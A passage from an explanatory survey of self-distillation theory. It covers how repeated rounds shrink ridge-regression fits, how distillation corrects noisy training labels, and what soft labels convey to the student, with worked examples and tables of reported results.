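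### How the original labels limit the shrinkage

With more than one round, the original labels also prevent collapse. Borup and Andersen studied chains in which every student trains on a blend of the original labels and the previous model's predictions. Let a = d/(d + λ) be the factor of a single fit and bₜ the factor after t rounds. Then

bₜ₊₁ = a · (ξbₜ + 1 − ξ)

If ξ is fixed between 0 and 1, the term 1 − ξ keeps adding some of the original labels back. The factor still falls every round, but instead of going to zero it levels off at

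d / (d + λ/(1 − ξ))

This is the factor of a single ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − ξ). With ξ = 0.5, infinitely many rounds of self-distillation have the same effect as doubling the penalty. So the student matches a single ridge fit in the limit, even though after one round it may not match one with any penalty.

Mixing in the original labels also limits how far apart the factors for different directions can get. In the two-direction example with λ = 0.1, three rounds of pure distillation raise the ratio of the strong factor to the weak one above 10. With ξ = 0.5, the ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.3, then to 2.5, and stays there. Borup and Andersen show that in general the ratio does not have to rise every round.

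In their own version of the noisy sine curve, they also chose the best weight for each round. The first round of distillation produced almost all of the change in the curve. This fits what happens in practice, where later rounds add little. Pure distillation can explain that only by overshooting.

### What repeated rounds can gain

In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh reach a much more optimistic conclusion about later rounds. They also keep the original labels in every round, but they let ξ take any value and differ between rounds, and they choose all the ξ values together to minimize the final model's error. More rounds then can't hurt, because a longer chain can always reproduce a shorter one.

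After k rounds, the factor in each direction is a polynomial in a, the factor of a single fit, and the k weights determine its coefficients. If the data matrix has rank r, then r directions have nonzero eigenvalues. If these eigenvalues are all different, r rounds are enough to give each of these directions its own factor. The ideal factor for a direction with a true amount θ and noise variance v is θ²/(θ² + v). Pareek and colleagues prove that r rounds can achieve all the ideal factors at once, for a suitable λ, and that no number of rounds can do better.

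Their main theorem concerns the excess risk, which is the average squared distance between the predictions and the true values at the training inputs. It leaves out the noise in the labels themselves, which no model can predict. The theorem describes a family of problems in which the nonzero eigenvalues all differ and the true coefficients lie entirely along one eigendirection, along with two technical conditions. With n examples and noise variance σ², the excess risk is

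- at most σ²/n for r rounds with the best weights,
- at least 0.98 · rσ²/n for ridge regression with any penalty,
- at least (0.99/512) · rσ²/n for one round with any penalty and any ξ.

The rank r can be as large as the number of input features, d, hence the claimed reduction by a factor of up to d. The gap arises because only one direction contains signal. If the eigenvalues are similar in size, ridge regression can't remove the noise in the other directions without also losing the signal, so noise in nearly all r directions adds to its error. Repeated self-distillation can keep the direction with the signal and drop the rest.

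The comparison with ridge regression is strong at any rank. The comparison with a single round is much weaker because, with the 512, the bounds guarantee an advantage for r rounds only if the rank is above 517. For smaller problems, the evidence is numerical. In a simulation with four directions, the lowest achievable error fell with each round and reached the theoretical minimum only after the fourth.

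Both main conditions matter. If all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, self-distillation scales every direction by the same factor, however many rounds there are, so it can't beat a tuned ridge fit. It also can't beat one if the true coefficients are equally large in every eigendirection, because the ideal factors are then exactly those of a ridge fit with one particular penalty.

The best weights also become larger as the eigenvalues get closer together. This is a practical problem because the theorem assumes that the weights are exactly right, and a small error in a large weight can undo the gain. To choose the weights, Pareek and colleagues rely on the error being quadratic in a suitable rearrangement of them. For one round, they train students with ξ = −1, 0 and 1, measure their errors on validation data, and calculate the lowest point of the parabola through the three results. Two rounds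 need more training runs but still don't require a search over every combination of weights.

In later rounds, Dang and colleagues blend the latest predictions with the previous round's labels rather than the original ones. With this scheme the error never rises, even if each weight is chosen only for the next round. If the student returns to the original labels and the weights are chosen one round at a time, two rounds can be worse than one. In simulations, Rinaldo and his co-authors found that the error became almost the same for every λ after a few rounds of their scheme, which they can't yet explain.

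### What remains when the teacher is well tuned

If the teacher already uses the ridge penalty with the lowest test error, E′(λ) is zero. The best ξ is then also zero, so one round of self-distillation with the same penalty gains nothing. For this teacher, the suspicion that self-distillation only repairs bad tuning is correct.

Mixing the teacher's predictions with the original labels can greatly reduce the error caused by a badly chosen ridge penalty. Dang and colleagues give exact formulas for data in which the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the coefficients have no preferred direction. In this setting, no method has a lower test error than the best ridge fit. When there are a fifth as many features as examples and the signal has twice the variance of the noise, a teacher with almost no penalty has a test error about 2.7% above that minimum, and the best student from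 that teacher is within 0.01% of it. If the penalty is so large that the teacher's predictions are close to zero, the teacher's error is about 147% above the minimum and the best student's is about 20% above it.

A student can beat the best ridge fit only if its teacher has some other penalty. Moving λ slightly away from its best value makes the teacher worse, and self-distillation then wins something back. Both amounts grow with the square of the distance moved, so the comparison comes down to their coefficients. The student wins if

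D(λ) < ½λ²E″(λ)

at the best λ, where E″ is the curvature of the error curve. Dang and colleagues call this the curvature test. In the two-direction example, the test succeeds when the signal is in the strong direction (0.023 against 0.031) and narrowly fails when it is in the weak one. On their real data, the test matched the outcome in all four cases.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Does the best student beat the best ridge fit? |
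|---|---|---|---|
| BlogFeedback | 2,619 | 280 | Yes |
| Air Quality | 5,175 | 8 | Yes |
| Communities and Crime | 398 | 99 | No |
| CIFAR-10 (network features) | 2,000 | 512 | No |

Passing the test guarantees an improvement, but the student can still beat the teacher when the test fails, as Rinaldo shows on a different split of the Air Quality data.

Pareek and colleagues also compared their students with tuned ridge regression on three UCI datasets. Two rounds of self-distillation beat ridge regression on two of the datasets, but self-distillation gave no improvement on the third, which covers household energy use. The largest gain was again on Air Quality, where the models predict nitrogen dioxide levels from sensor readings. The mean squared error on test data was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two, which is 47% lower than for ridge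 regression.

The noise reduction in their theorem probably doesn't explain this impressive figure. With only eight features and thousands of examples, label noise should add little to the error of an ordinary fit. The chosen weights, −0.9 and −16.2, also don't reduce noise, because they turn a factor of 0.5 into about 2.7, whereas the theorem's ideal factors never exceed 1. A more likely cause is that the data change over time. Dang and colleagues trained on the earlier part of the same dataset and tested on the later part, and they describe a shift between the two. Flexible weights, tuned on suitable validation data, could partly correct for such a shift.

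All of these one-round results also require the teacher and student to use the same λ. In simulations, Rinaldo found much lower errors when the student had its own penalty, but no theory covers this case yet. The restriction matters for neural networks, where the student's training settings may differ from the teacher's. Kim and colleagues' language model improved on a teacher they had tuned extensively. Ridge regression theory with a shared penalty predicts no gain from a perfectly tuned teacher, so their result needs another explanation, such as different settings for the student, the new text that the teacher generated, or a change in the features the network learns.

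## Correcting wrong training labels

Label noise in ridge regression shifts each numerical label by a random amount, whereas in classification it means that some training photographs have the wrong class. A teacher that doesn't fit its labels exactly will disagree with some of the wrong ones, so a student trained on its predictions may learn from better labels than the teacher did.

### How averaging corrects a label

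Suppose a training set contains a group of similar cat photographs, and someone has randomly labelled 30% of them as dogs. A teacher that partly memorizes its labels and partly learns what the group has in common might output 0.6 times a photograph's own label plus 0.4 times the group's average label. If a cat label counts as 1 and a dog label as 0, the average is 0.7, so the teacher gives a mislabelled cat a probability of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of being a cat.

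The student fits the teacher's predictions in the same way. Their average is still 0.7, so the student gives the same photograph 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.448. After a second round of distillation, the prediction rises to 0.549, and the model classifies the photograph correctly.

| Model | Mislabelled cat | Correctly labelled cat | New cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.280 | 0.880 | 0.700 |
| Student, one round | 0.448 | 0.808 | 0.700 |
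| Student, two rounds | 0.549 | 0.765 | 0.700 |

Each round multiplies the influence of a photograph's own label by 0.6, so all the predictions move towards 0.7. The predictions for correctly labelled cats fall somewhat but stay above one half.

This works only if most of the labels in the group are correct. If 60% of the cats have the wrong label, the average label is 0.4 and the predictions move towards that. Predictions for the correctly labelled cats start at 0.76 and fall to 0.478 after three rounds of distillation. That is below 0.5, so the model now misclassifies cats it originally got right.

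Systematic errors cause the same problem even when they are a minority. Suppose the mislabeled 30% are all the hairless cats. These look more like each other than like other cats, so the model averages each one's label mostly with those of other hairless cats, which are also wrong. More rounds of distillation can't help, because none of the similar examples have the correct label.

The last column of the table shows a different limitation. Because a new photograph has no label of its own, it receives the group average of 0.7. The teacher already classified it correctly, so distillation has corrected the training labels without improving accuracy on new data.

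Correcting wrong labels helps on new data only if those labels also make the teacher misclassify new inputs. This can happen when each new photograph closely resembles one particular training photograph. If the teacher's prediction for a new photograph is 0.6 times the label of its closest match plus 0.4 times the group average, the teacher misclassifies the 30% of new cats whose closest match has the wrong label, and two rounds correct these as well. It can also happen when there are too few examples for the errors to average out, so they tilt the boundary between the classes. It therefore matters whether a theorem about label correction concerns the noisy training points or new data.

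### Why subtracting the noisy labels can help

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) starts with linear regression, where each label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance γ². It measures the distance between the student's coefficients and the true ones. At least when the input features are independent standard Gaussians, the square of this distance equals the expected squared prediction error on new data.

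In an eigendirection where the teacher's factor is a, the student's factor is a · [1 − ξ(1 − a)]. Raising ξ from 0 to 1 shrinks this factor, which lowers the variance and raises the bias. The variance in that direction reaches zero only at ξ = 1/(1 − a), which is always greater than 1, so at ξ = 1 the variance is still falling in every direction. With enough noise, the further drop in variance from raising ξ past 1 outweighs the added bias.

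By their formula, the best ξ is positive when γ² exceeds λ times a weighted average of the squared true coefficients (λ here is for a loss that sums squared errors rather than averaging them). The best ξ grows with γ² and approaches a limit above 1 as the noise becomes very large. With the best ξ, the student beats the teacher at every noise level except the one where the best ξ is zero.

The cat example shows why a weight above 1, which subtracts the original labels, can work. At ξ = 2.5, the student's target is 2.5 times the teacher's prediction minus 1.5 times the original label. This gives 2.5 × 0.28 − 0 = 0.7 for a mislabelled cat and 2.5 × 0.88 − 1.5 = 0.7 for a correctly labelled one. The targets are equal because the subtraction removes exactly the part of each prediction that the teacher had memorized. With ξ = 1.5, the student already corrects the mislabelled cats in one round instead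 of two, giving them a 0.532 probability of being cats.

### A noise range for classification

Das and Sanghavi study logistic regression with two equally common classes, where a fraction p of the labels in each class are wrong. They assume that any two training inputs from the same class are equally similar and that inputs from different classes have zero similarity. The teacher and student use the same regularization penalty, and the student is trained only on the teacher's soft labels.

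The outcome then depends on which of three ranges p falls in. With little noise, the teacher gets everything right and distillation has nothing to correct. In a middle range, the teacher repeats every wrong label while the student corrects them all. With still more noise, both repeat the wrong labels. The middle range depends on the penalty. The theorem guarantees that it includes noise levels of 42.3–47.5% for the strongest of three penalties, 37.5–46.1% for the next and 37.8–44.4% for the weakest. Numerical solutions show that the true ranges are wider.

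Das and Sanghavi state this theorem for accuracy on the whole population, which they equate with training accuracy in the limit of infinitely many examples. But the teacher's accuracy of 1 − p is the share of training points with correct labels. A new point has no training label for the teacher to repeat. If the point is equally similar to every training point of its class, their equations imply that the teacher classifies it correctly whenever p is below one half. The theorem is best read as a result about the noisy training points.

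Their experiments do measure accuracy on new photographs. They deliberately corrupted the labels and trained only the final layer of an image network, using features from an earlier training run. The table gives the student's test accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, for pure distillation with random errors.

| Wrong labels | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
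| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

The gain rises steadily with the label noise. With half the labels wrong, raising the weight ξ above 1 increased the gain further on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes. The gain reached 10.04 points at ξ = 1.5. With features from a different network, it rose from 2.01 points at ξ = 1 to 5.86 at ξ = 3.5.

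However, the weight decay was the same at every noise level in the table. Noisier labels require stronger weight decay, so the teacher probably became more under-regularized as the noise increased. Tuning the teacher's weight decay could therefore have produced some of the gain without distillation.

### Label averaging with many classes

The cat example is a special case of a formula from Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*. They too keep the features fixed, and assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on whether they share a true class. They also replace the softmax with a straight-line approximation, which is accurate when the scores are small. After t fits, counting the teacher's as the first, the output for a training input is

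uᵗ · (its own label) + (vᵗ − uᵗ) · (average label of its true class) + (1 − vᵗ) · (equal probabilities)

where 0 < u < v < 1. The cats correspond to u = 0.6 and the limiting case v = 1.

The factors u and v are the shrinkage factors of ridge regression. Differences between classes lie in directions with large eigenvalues, and each fit shrinks them by a factor of v. Differences between the labels within a class lie in directions with small eigenvalues, and each fit shrinks them by a factor of u. Random label errors mostly produce differences within a class. At least in this model, label averaging is therefore repeated shrinkage in the favourable case where the signal lies in the directions with large eigenvalues.

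By the formula, every label is corrected exactly when, in each class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of any particular wrong label by more than 1/((v/u)ᵗ − 1). The required margin shrinks with every round. With two classes and the ratio from the cat example, one round corrects all the labels if fewer than 22% are wrong, and two rounds do if fewer than 36% are. With ten classes and errors spread evenly among them, the limits are 39% and 65%. More rounds can raise the limit towards 90%, because the correct label only has to be the most common one in its class.

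This theorem is also about training points. Jeong and Chung refer to population accuracy, but they derive it from outputs that depend on each point's own noisy label.

As the rounds continue, vᵗ also goes to zero and the outputs approach equal probabilities for all classes. Jeong and Chung expect this to lower accuracy. In the formula, however, the correct class keeps the highest probability even as its lead shrinks toward zero, so any actual decline must come from something the formula leaves out.

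They also propose a shortcut that trains the student on labels with probability ½ on each of the teacher's two most likely classes. If the correct label is the most common one in its class, it is always among those two, and a single round corrects everything. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels wrong, test accuracy rose from 42.7% for the teacher to 44.8% after one ordinary round and 45.3% after three. One round of the shortcut reached 47.5%. With 70% of the labels wrong, the shortcut was slightly worse than ordinary distillation (52.0% against 52.9%), so it is better only when the labels are very bad.

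### Retraining on hard labels

A teacher can also give the student only its most likely class for each example. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can reduce error on new data, a result that the two classification theorems above do not establish.

The classifier multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. The two classes are centred on μ and −μ with a gap between them, so each correctly labelled example contributes a vector that points roughly along μ. A wrong label reverses its example's contribution. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the signal in the average shrinks to 1 − 2p of its original size, while the random part stays about the same size, so n noisy labels are about as useful as n(1 − 2p)² clean ones.

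At p = 0.4, 10,000 labels are only about as useful as 400 clean ones. If the teacher's predictions for the same inputs are wrong only 20% of the time, retraining on those predictions could be about as useful as having 3,600 clean labels. The second estimate assumes the teacher's mistakes are random, but they cluster near the boundary between the classes, and each depends on the whole training set. Most of the difficulty of the proof comes from handling this dependence.

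The theorem guarantees that the student beats the teacher if p is close enough to one half and the number of examples n is between d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², where d is the number of input features. These limits leave out constants, a logarithm and the separation between the classes. Below the lower limit, the teacher's predictions are not reliably better than the labels it received. The upper limit may be an artefact of the proof. How close p must be to one half depends on a constant whose value Das and colleagues don't give, so we can't tell whether the theorem covers, for example, 30% noise.

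How much retraining helps depends heavily on how well separated the classes are. In one simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same noise and number of examples but classes closer together, retraining did not improve accuracy.

Retraining also improved accuracy under label differential privacy, which protects people's answers by randomly changing some labels before training. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest protection, only 32.6% of the labels were correct, but 59.3% of the teacher's predictions for the same photographs were. Retraining on all the predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on photographs where the prediction matched the given label raised it to 63.8%, even though this used just 31% of the training set.

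The student can improve on its teacher even when its labels contain more errors than the teacher's did. In their CIFAR-100 experiment with the weakest protection, the teacher's predictions were slightly less accurate than the given labels (66.5% against 68.1%), yet retraining on all of the predictions raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. Perhaps the teacher's mistakes do less damage than random ones because they tend to confuse similar-looking classes.

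Mobahi and colleagues' unexplained improvement with hard labels on ordinary CIFAR data may be related, but those labels contained few errors to begin with.

### Well-tuned teachers with noisy labels

In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) compare the student with the best possible teacher, which neither the theorem on hard labels nor the one on logistic regression does. Their inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and their classifiers are linear. They optimize the penalty separately for each round, along with the temperature for the soft labels, and calculate the error on new data. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous, but the results agree well with their simulations.

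Without label noise, one round of self-distillation with squared error lowers the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. The gain grows with the noise, without a sharp threshold. When the gain is large, the teacher's hard labels work nearly as well as its soft ones, which suggests the benefit comes mainly from correcting wrong labels.

The gain also depends on the amount of data. Takanami and colleagues examine the case where 40% of the labels are wrong. The improvement is largest between about 0.2 and 10 training examples per input feature. With fewer examples, the teacher is too inaccurate to correct many labels. With more, three rounds of distillation bring the error close to what clean labels would give, but the teacher is already good, so the improvement is small.

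An experiment on real photographs partly confirmed this. A linear classifier was trained to separate cats from dogs using features from a pretrained ResNet-18, with 40% of the training labels wrong. One round of self-distillation improved performance by about 5% at intermediate sample sizes and hardly at all at large ones. The experiment could not test the predicted decline for small samples, because that would have required too few photographs.

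Too many rounds can push the error toward 50%, which is random guessing, if every round has an extremely large penalty and there is too little data for the spread of the inputs. The signal in the weights peaks after a few rounds while the noise keeps growing. Stopping at the peak works almost as well as tuning every round.

Unequal class sizes also cause the model to assign more and more examples to one class, because the penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant term that sets the boundary's position. Takanami and colleagues fix this by keeping the teacher's constant term in later rounds.

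### The best combination of labels and predictions

A model's prediction and a noisy label are both evidence about the true class, so ideally the student would use both. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to combine them for a similar mixture of two Gaussian clouds. In the limit of many examples and features, the student has the lowest error on new data when it is trained on the target 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the true label is +1 given the model's score and the noisy label.

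By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the model's score implies odds of 9 to 1 for +1, and the given label is −1. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the label multiplies the odds for +1 by 3/7. The odds become 27 to 7, so q, the probability of +1, is 0.79 and the target is 0.59. The student should still predict +1, but with less confidence than the model's score implies. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the odds for +1 become 1 to 11, and the student should predict −1.

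For any p strictly between 0 and ½, this student beats its teacher in their model. The formula's options include training on the given labels alone, which is best only if the labels are all correct or the model's score carries no information. Retraining therefore gains nothing when p = 0. The guarantee also requires knowing the noise rate and the separation of the classes. Javanmard and colleagues adapted the formula for training a final layer on pretrained features, and report that it outperformed earlier retraining methods when the noise was high.

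This formula always counts a given label in its own favour, which is compatible with the advice to subtract noisy labels because the two start from different scores. Before combining the evidence, the procedure of Javanmard and colleagues subtracts a correction from each point's score. In the first round, this correction is almost exactly the contribution of the point's own label. An ordinary teacher's prediction still includes that contribution. In the cat example, ξ = 2.5 removed it and left the group average. So a weight above 1 can help because the noisy label already has too much influence on the teacher's prediction.

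### Fitting clean labels first

Corrections also depend on when training stops. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, argue that a large network fits the informative part of its training data before the noise. They describe this with the eigendirections of the neural tangent kernel.

The cat example can be worked through with gradient flow, assuming that the average label lies in a direction with eigenvalue 1, each photograph's deviation from it lies in directions with eigenvalue 0.1, and every prediction starts at one half. At training time 2.88, the model has fitted 94% of the average but only 25% of the deviations, and it assigns a mislabelled cat a probability of 0.51 of being a cat. By time 10, it has fitted 63% of the deviations and the probability has fallen to 0.26. A teacher must therefore stop training early to pass on the corrected label instead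 of the original mistake.

A teacher that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, cannot correct any of them. Dong and colleagues therefore distil continuously within a single training run, using the network's earlier predictions to help set its later targets. They report better test accuracy without having to choose a stopping time, and prove that the trained network separates the training data with a margin. The proof covers only the training points, so better performance on new data is expected but not guaranteed. Their method also differs from ordinary self-distillation, in which the labels stay fixed throughout a round.

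Ordinary experiments can involve early stopping too. In their CIFAR experiments, Das and colleagues used 5,000 correctly labelled photographs to decide when to stop training, which may partly explain why their teachers' predictions were so much better than the given labels.

The same order of learning appears when the noise comes from a teacher's mistakes rather than random flips. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) trained a small language model to analyse the grammar of sentences, using labels from a much larger model. The student fitted the more accurate labels sooner, and midway through training some of its analyses were better than the labels it was learning from. With 50 human-labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, the teacher scored 74.5 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy and the student scored 77.2.

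Training the student on only the labels it had fitted most closely raised its score to 78.1, which supports the idea that the labels a model fits early tend to be better. Retraining the student on its own output, which is closer to self-distillation, added only 0.1 points on this dataset but 1.6 on a collection of biomedical articles. The student's initial lead over its teacher is weaker evidence about self-distillation, because the two models differ and the student saw many additional sentences.

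### Gains on nearly clean data

Self-distillation also improves networks trained on ordinary benchmarks, where few labels are wrong and label correction can't explain much of the gain. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, Pham and colleagues' student beat its teacher by 2.5 percentage points. Das and Sanghavi measured a smaller gain of 2.1 points on the same benchmark with half of the labels wrong, and their student did slightly worse than its teacher when the labels were clean.

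Pham and colleagues kept half the weight on the original labels and used data augmentation, whereas Das and Sanghavi used pure distillation without augmentation. But the most obvious difference is that Das and Sanghavi trained only the final layer, while Pham and colleagues trained the whole network. Takanami and colleagues, who calculate very small gains for clean labels, also use linear models with fixed features. If training the whole network is what matters, the gain on clean data depends on what the student's earlier layers learn, which none of these theories of label correction describes.

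## What soft labels tell the student

An older explanation than label correction is that even a correct hard label leaves out useful information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that a trained classifier gives every wrong class some probability, and that these probabilities differ enormously. A classifier is unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. It might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse, although both images have the same hard label. Researchers use the term "dark knowledge" for the information a soft label carries beyond its top class.

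That name covers three separate claims:

- **Similarity.** The probabilities of the wrong classes show which classes an image resembles.
- **Confidence weighting.** The teacher's top probability is lower for difficult or ambiguous examples, so these examples have less influence on the student.
- **Variance reduction.** A hard label is a single random draw from the classes an input could have. A soft label averages over the possible draws, which makes the training signal less noisy.

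Hinton and colleagues supported their claims about similarity and variance with experiments that showed large effects. In one, they trained a speech recognition network on 3% of its usual data. It classified 44.5% of the test frames (short slices of audio) correctly with hard labels, and 57.0% with soft labels from a network trained on all the data. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the images used to train a student on handwritten digits. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted one of its constants to suit that set.

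However, both teachers had trained on examples that their students never saw, so the soft labels could pass on information from that extra data. Self-distillation has no extra data. The students in these experiments also scored below their teachers (the speech teacher scored 58.9%), so the results show that soft labels can convey a lot of information, but they don't explain how a student could beat its teacher.

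### How a soft label changes the gradient

Furlanello and colleagues looked for dark knowledge in the gradient of the student's loss. Let sᵢ be the student's probability for class i and tᵢ the teacher's, and let c be the correct class. In pure distillation at T = 1, the gradient with respect to the student's score for each class is

- s_c − t_c for the correct class,
- sᵢ − tᵢ for each wrong class.

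With a hard label, these become s_c − 1 and sᵢ. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient.

The teacher labels the photograph 94.7% cat, 4.7% dog and 0.6% truck. If the student currently gives it 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% truck, the gradients with the hard label are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so training pushes the dog and truck scores down equally. With the soft label, the gradients are −0.147, 0.053 and 0.094, so training pushes the truck score down almost twice as hard as the dog score, which illustrates the similarity claim.

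The correct class also gets a smaller push, 0.147 instead of 0.2. Furlanello and colleagues compare this to importance weighting, which multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by a weight. Here the weight is the teacher's probability t_c divided by the sum of these probabilities over the batch. The comparison is only approximate, because a weighted hard label keeps pushing the student's probability towards 1, though more slowly, while a soft label stops pushing once the student reaches t_c.

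### Confidence weights and shuffled probabilities

Furlanello and colleagues trained two more kinds of student on CIFAR-100 to separate the two effects. The first kept only the confidence weights, training on the original hard labels with each example weighted by the teacher's highest probability for it. The second kept the teacher's highest probability as a target but randomly shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other classes, so for a picture of a cat, the probability the teacher gave to "dog" might go to "truck". The table gives the test errors in percent for four sizes of DenseNet, a type of image network.

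| Network | Teacher | Soft labels | Confidence weights only | Shuffled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

On average, the intact soft labels lowered the error by 0.99 points, the shuffled ones by 0.38 and the confidence weights by 0.11.

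The shuffled labels contain no information about which wrong classes an image resembles, yet they helped all four networks, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. It probably accounts for part of the gain, because shuffling removed more than half of that gain.

The weights alone helped two networks, made no difference to one and hurt the largest. (The paper's text reports three improvements, but the table shows a tie for DenseNet-80-80.) This rules out confidence weighting as the main source of the gain in these experiments. It is weaker evidence about whether weighting could ever help, because these teachers classified almost every training photograph correctly and were probably very confident about most of them, which would make the weights nearly equal.

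The differences are also small compared with the effect of the random seed. Two students of the smallest teacher, trained on the same soft labels with different seeds, had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%. The improvement from shuffled labels is more convincing than any single entry because it appears in all four rows.

*Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) tested the teacher's confidence weights again on CIFAR-10, comparing them with the same weights shuffled among the examples in a batch and with random weights. It concluded that the teacher's confidence is not one of the effective components of distillation.

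### Label smoothing that varies by example

The shuffled labels still specify how confident the student should be about each photograph. If the shuffle changes at every training step, the student's average target gives one class the teacher's top probability and splits the remainder equally among the other classes.

This resembles label smoothing, a common technique that makes hard labels slightly less certain. A smoothed label might be 85% cat, 7.5% dog and 7.5% truck. Ordinary label smoothing gives every cat this same target, whether the cat looks typical or odd. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) argue that self-distillation works better because the amount of smoothing depends on the example.

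They derive both methods from the same Bayesian model, in which each input has unknown class probabilities and a prior distribution over what these might be. The most probable estimate given one observed label minimizes the cross-entropy with that label plus

β · Σᵢ πᵢ · (−log sᵢ)

where πᵢ is the prior's share for class i and β its strength. Setting every πᵢ to one over the number of classes gives label smoothing. Setting πᵢ to the teacher's probability at temperature T gives the distillation loss, apart from an extra weight for each example. Zhang and Sabuncu found that at useful temperatures these weights are too similar to make much difference. As T grows without limit, the teacher's probabilities become equal and self-distillation turns into label smoothing.

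To compare self-distillation and label smoothing fairly, the teacher's temperature was set so that both methods gave the correct class an average target of about 0.85. The student's loss had ξ = 0.4. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison, which covered two types of network and three image datasets, with five runs each. The average amount of smoothing therefore doesn't explain the whole gain.

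The soft labels in this comparison vary in how much smoothing they apply, but they also contain information about which classes are similar. Zhang and Sabuncu tried to remove the similarity information with a method they call Beta smoothing. It smooths each label more or less depending on how confident the network is about the example, compared with the rest of the batch, and divides the remainder equally among the wrong classes. Beta smoothing beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one comparison. It roughly matched self-distillation on a dataset of bird species, but self-distillation was usually better elsewhere. So varying the smoothing seems to help by itself, and the rest of self-distillation's advantage could come from the similarity information or from the teacher's better judgement of which examples are difficult. Zhang and Sabuncu did not tune any method's settings, so tuning might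 change the ranking.

They also measured confidence diversity, their term for how widely the teacher's probability for the correct class varies across the training set. Over ten rounds of pure self-distillation on CIFAR-100, it tended to rise along with test accuracy. But a single round at a higher temperature improved accuracy much more than all ten rounds at T = 1. Accuracy stopped rising at about T = 2.5, where diversity also levelled off, even though the average uncertainty of the labels kept growing. This is only a correlation, since temperature changes many properties of the labels at once.

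### Lower variance from true probabilities

The explanations so far assume that an uncertain label can be better than a correct hard one. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) give a statistical reason for this in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. Some inputs are ambiguous. A blurred photograph, for example, could show either of two classes. The ideal soft label gives the true probabilities of each class for that input, which they call the Bayes class-probabilities.

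Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.7, and the model predicts exactly that. With a hard label, the log loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 if the label turns out to be class 1 and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 if it doesn't. The average loss is 0.611 and the variance is

0.7 × 0.3 × (1.204 − 0.357)² ≈ 0.15

With the exact soft label, the loss is always 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, so its variance is zero. Hard labels give the same loss on average but add noise, which is larger for overconfident predictions. If the model predicts 0.9, the variance with hard labels is 1.01.

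Across a whole training set, the loss also varies because some inputs are harder than others, and soft labels don't remove that variation. Menon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model and N training examples, the variance of the average loss is never higher with exact soft labels than with hard ones. The difference is 1/N times the average variance due to the random label. It is zero only if, for every input, the loss is the same for all the classes that could occur, either because only one class is possible or because the model gives the possible classes equal probabilities.

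Less noise makes it easier to tell a good model from a bad one. With hard labels on five training inputs like the one above, a prediction of 0.3 has a lower loss than a prediction of 0.7 whenever at most two of the labels are class 1. This happens in 16% of training sets, but never with exact soft labels.

Menon and colleagues use this to bound the loss on new data. The bound includes a penalty proportional to the square root of the variance divided by N. They also compared the two kinds of label by training logistic regression on artificial data with known probabilities. Soft labels gave clearly better accuracy with small training sets, and the advantage shrank as the sets grew.

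*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the variance result follows directly from a standard formula and does not explain why the student's accuracy improves. The objection is partly fair, because a better upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a lower loss, and a lower log loss doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. But the example with five inputs shows how noise in the labels can make training favor the wrong class.

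### Teachers with imperfect probabilities

A real teacher only estimates the class probabilities. Menon and colleagues show that for a fixed student model, the expected squared gap between its average loss on the soft labels and its true expected loss is at most

(variance of the soft-label loss)/N + C · (average distance between the teacher's and the true probabilities)²

where C is a constant. More training examples reduce the first term but not the second. The teacher's distance from the truth has its own bias and variance, because a simple teacher may be systematically wrong while a flexible one may change a lot from one training set to another.

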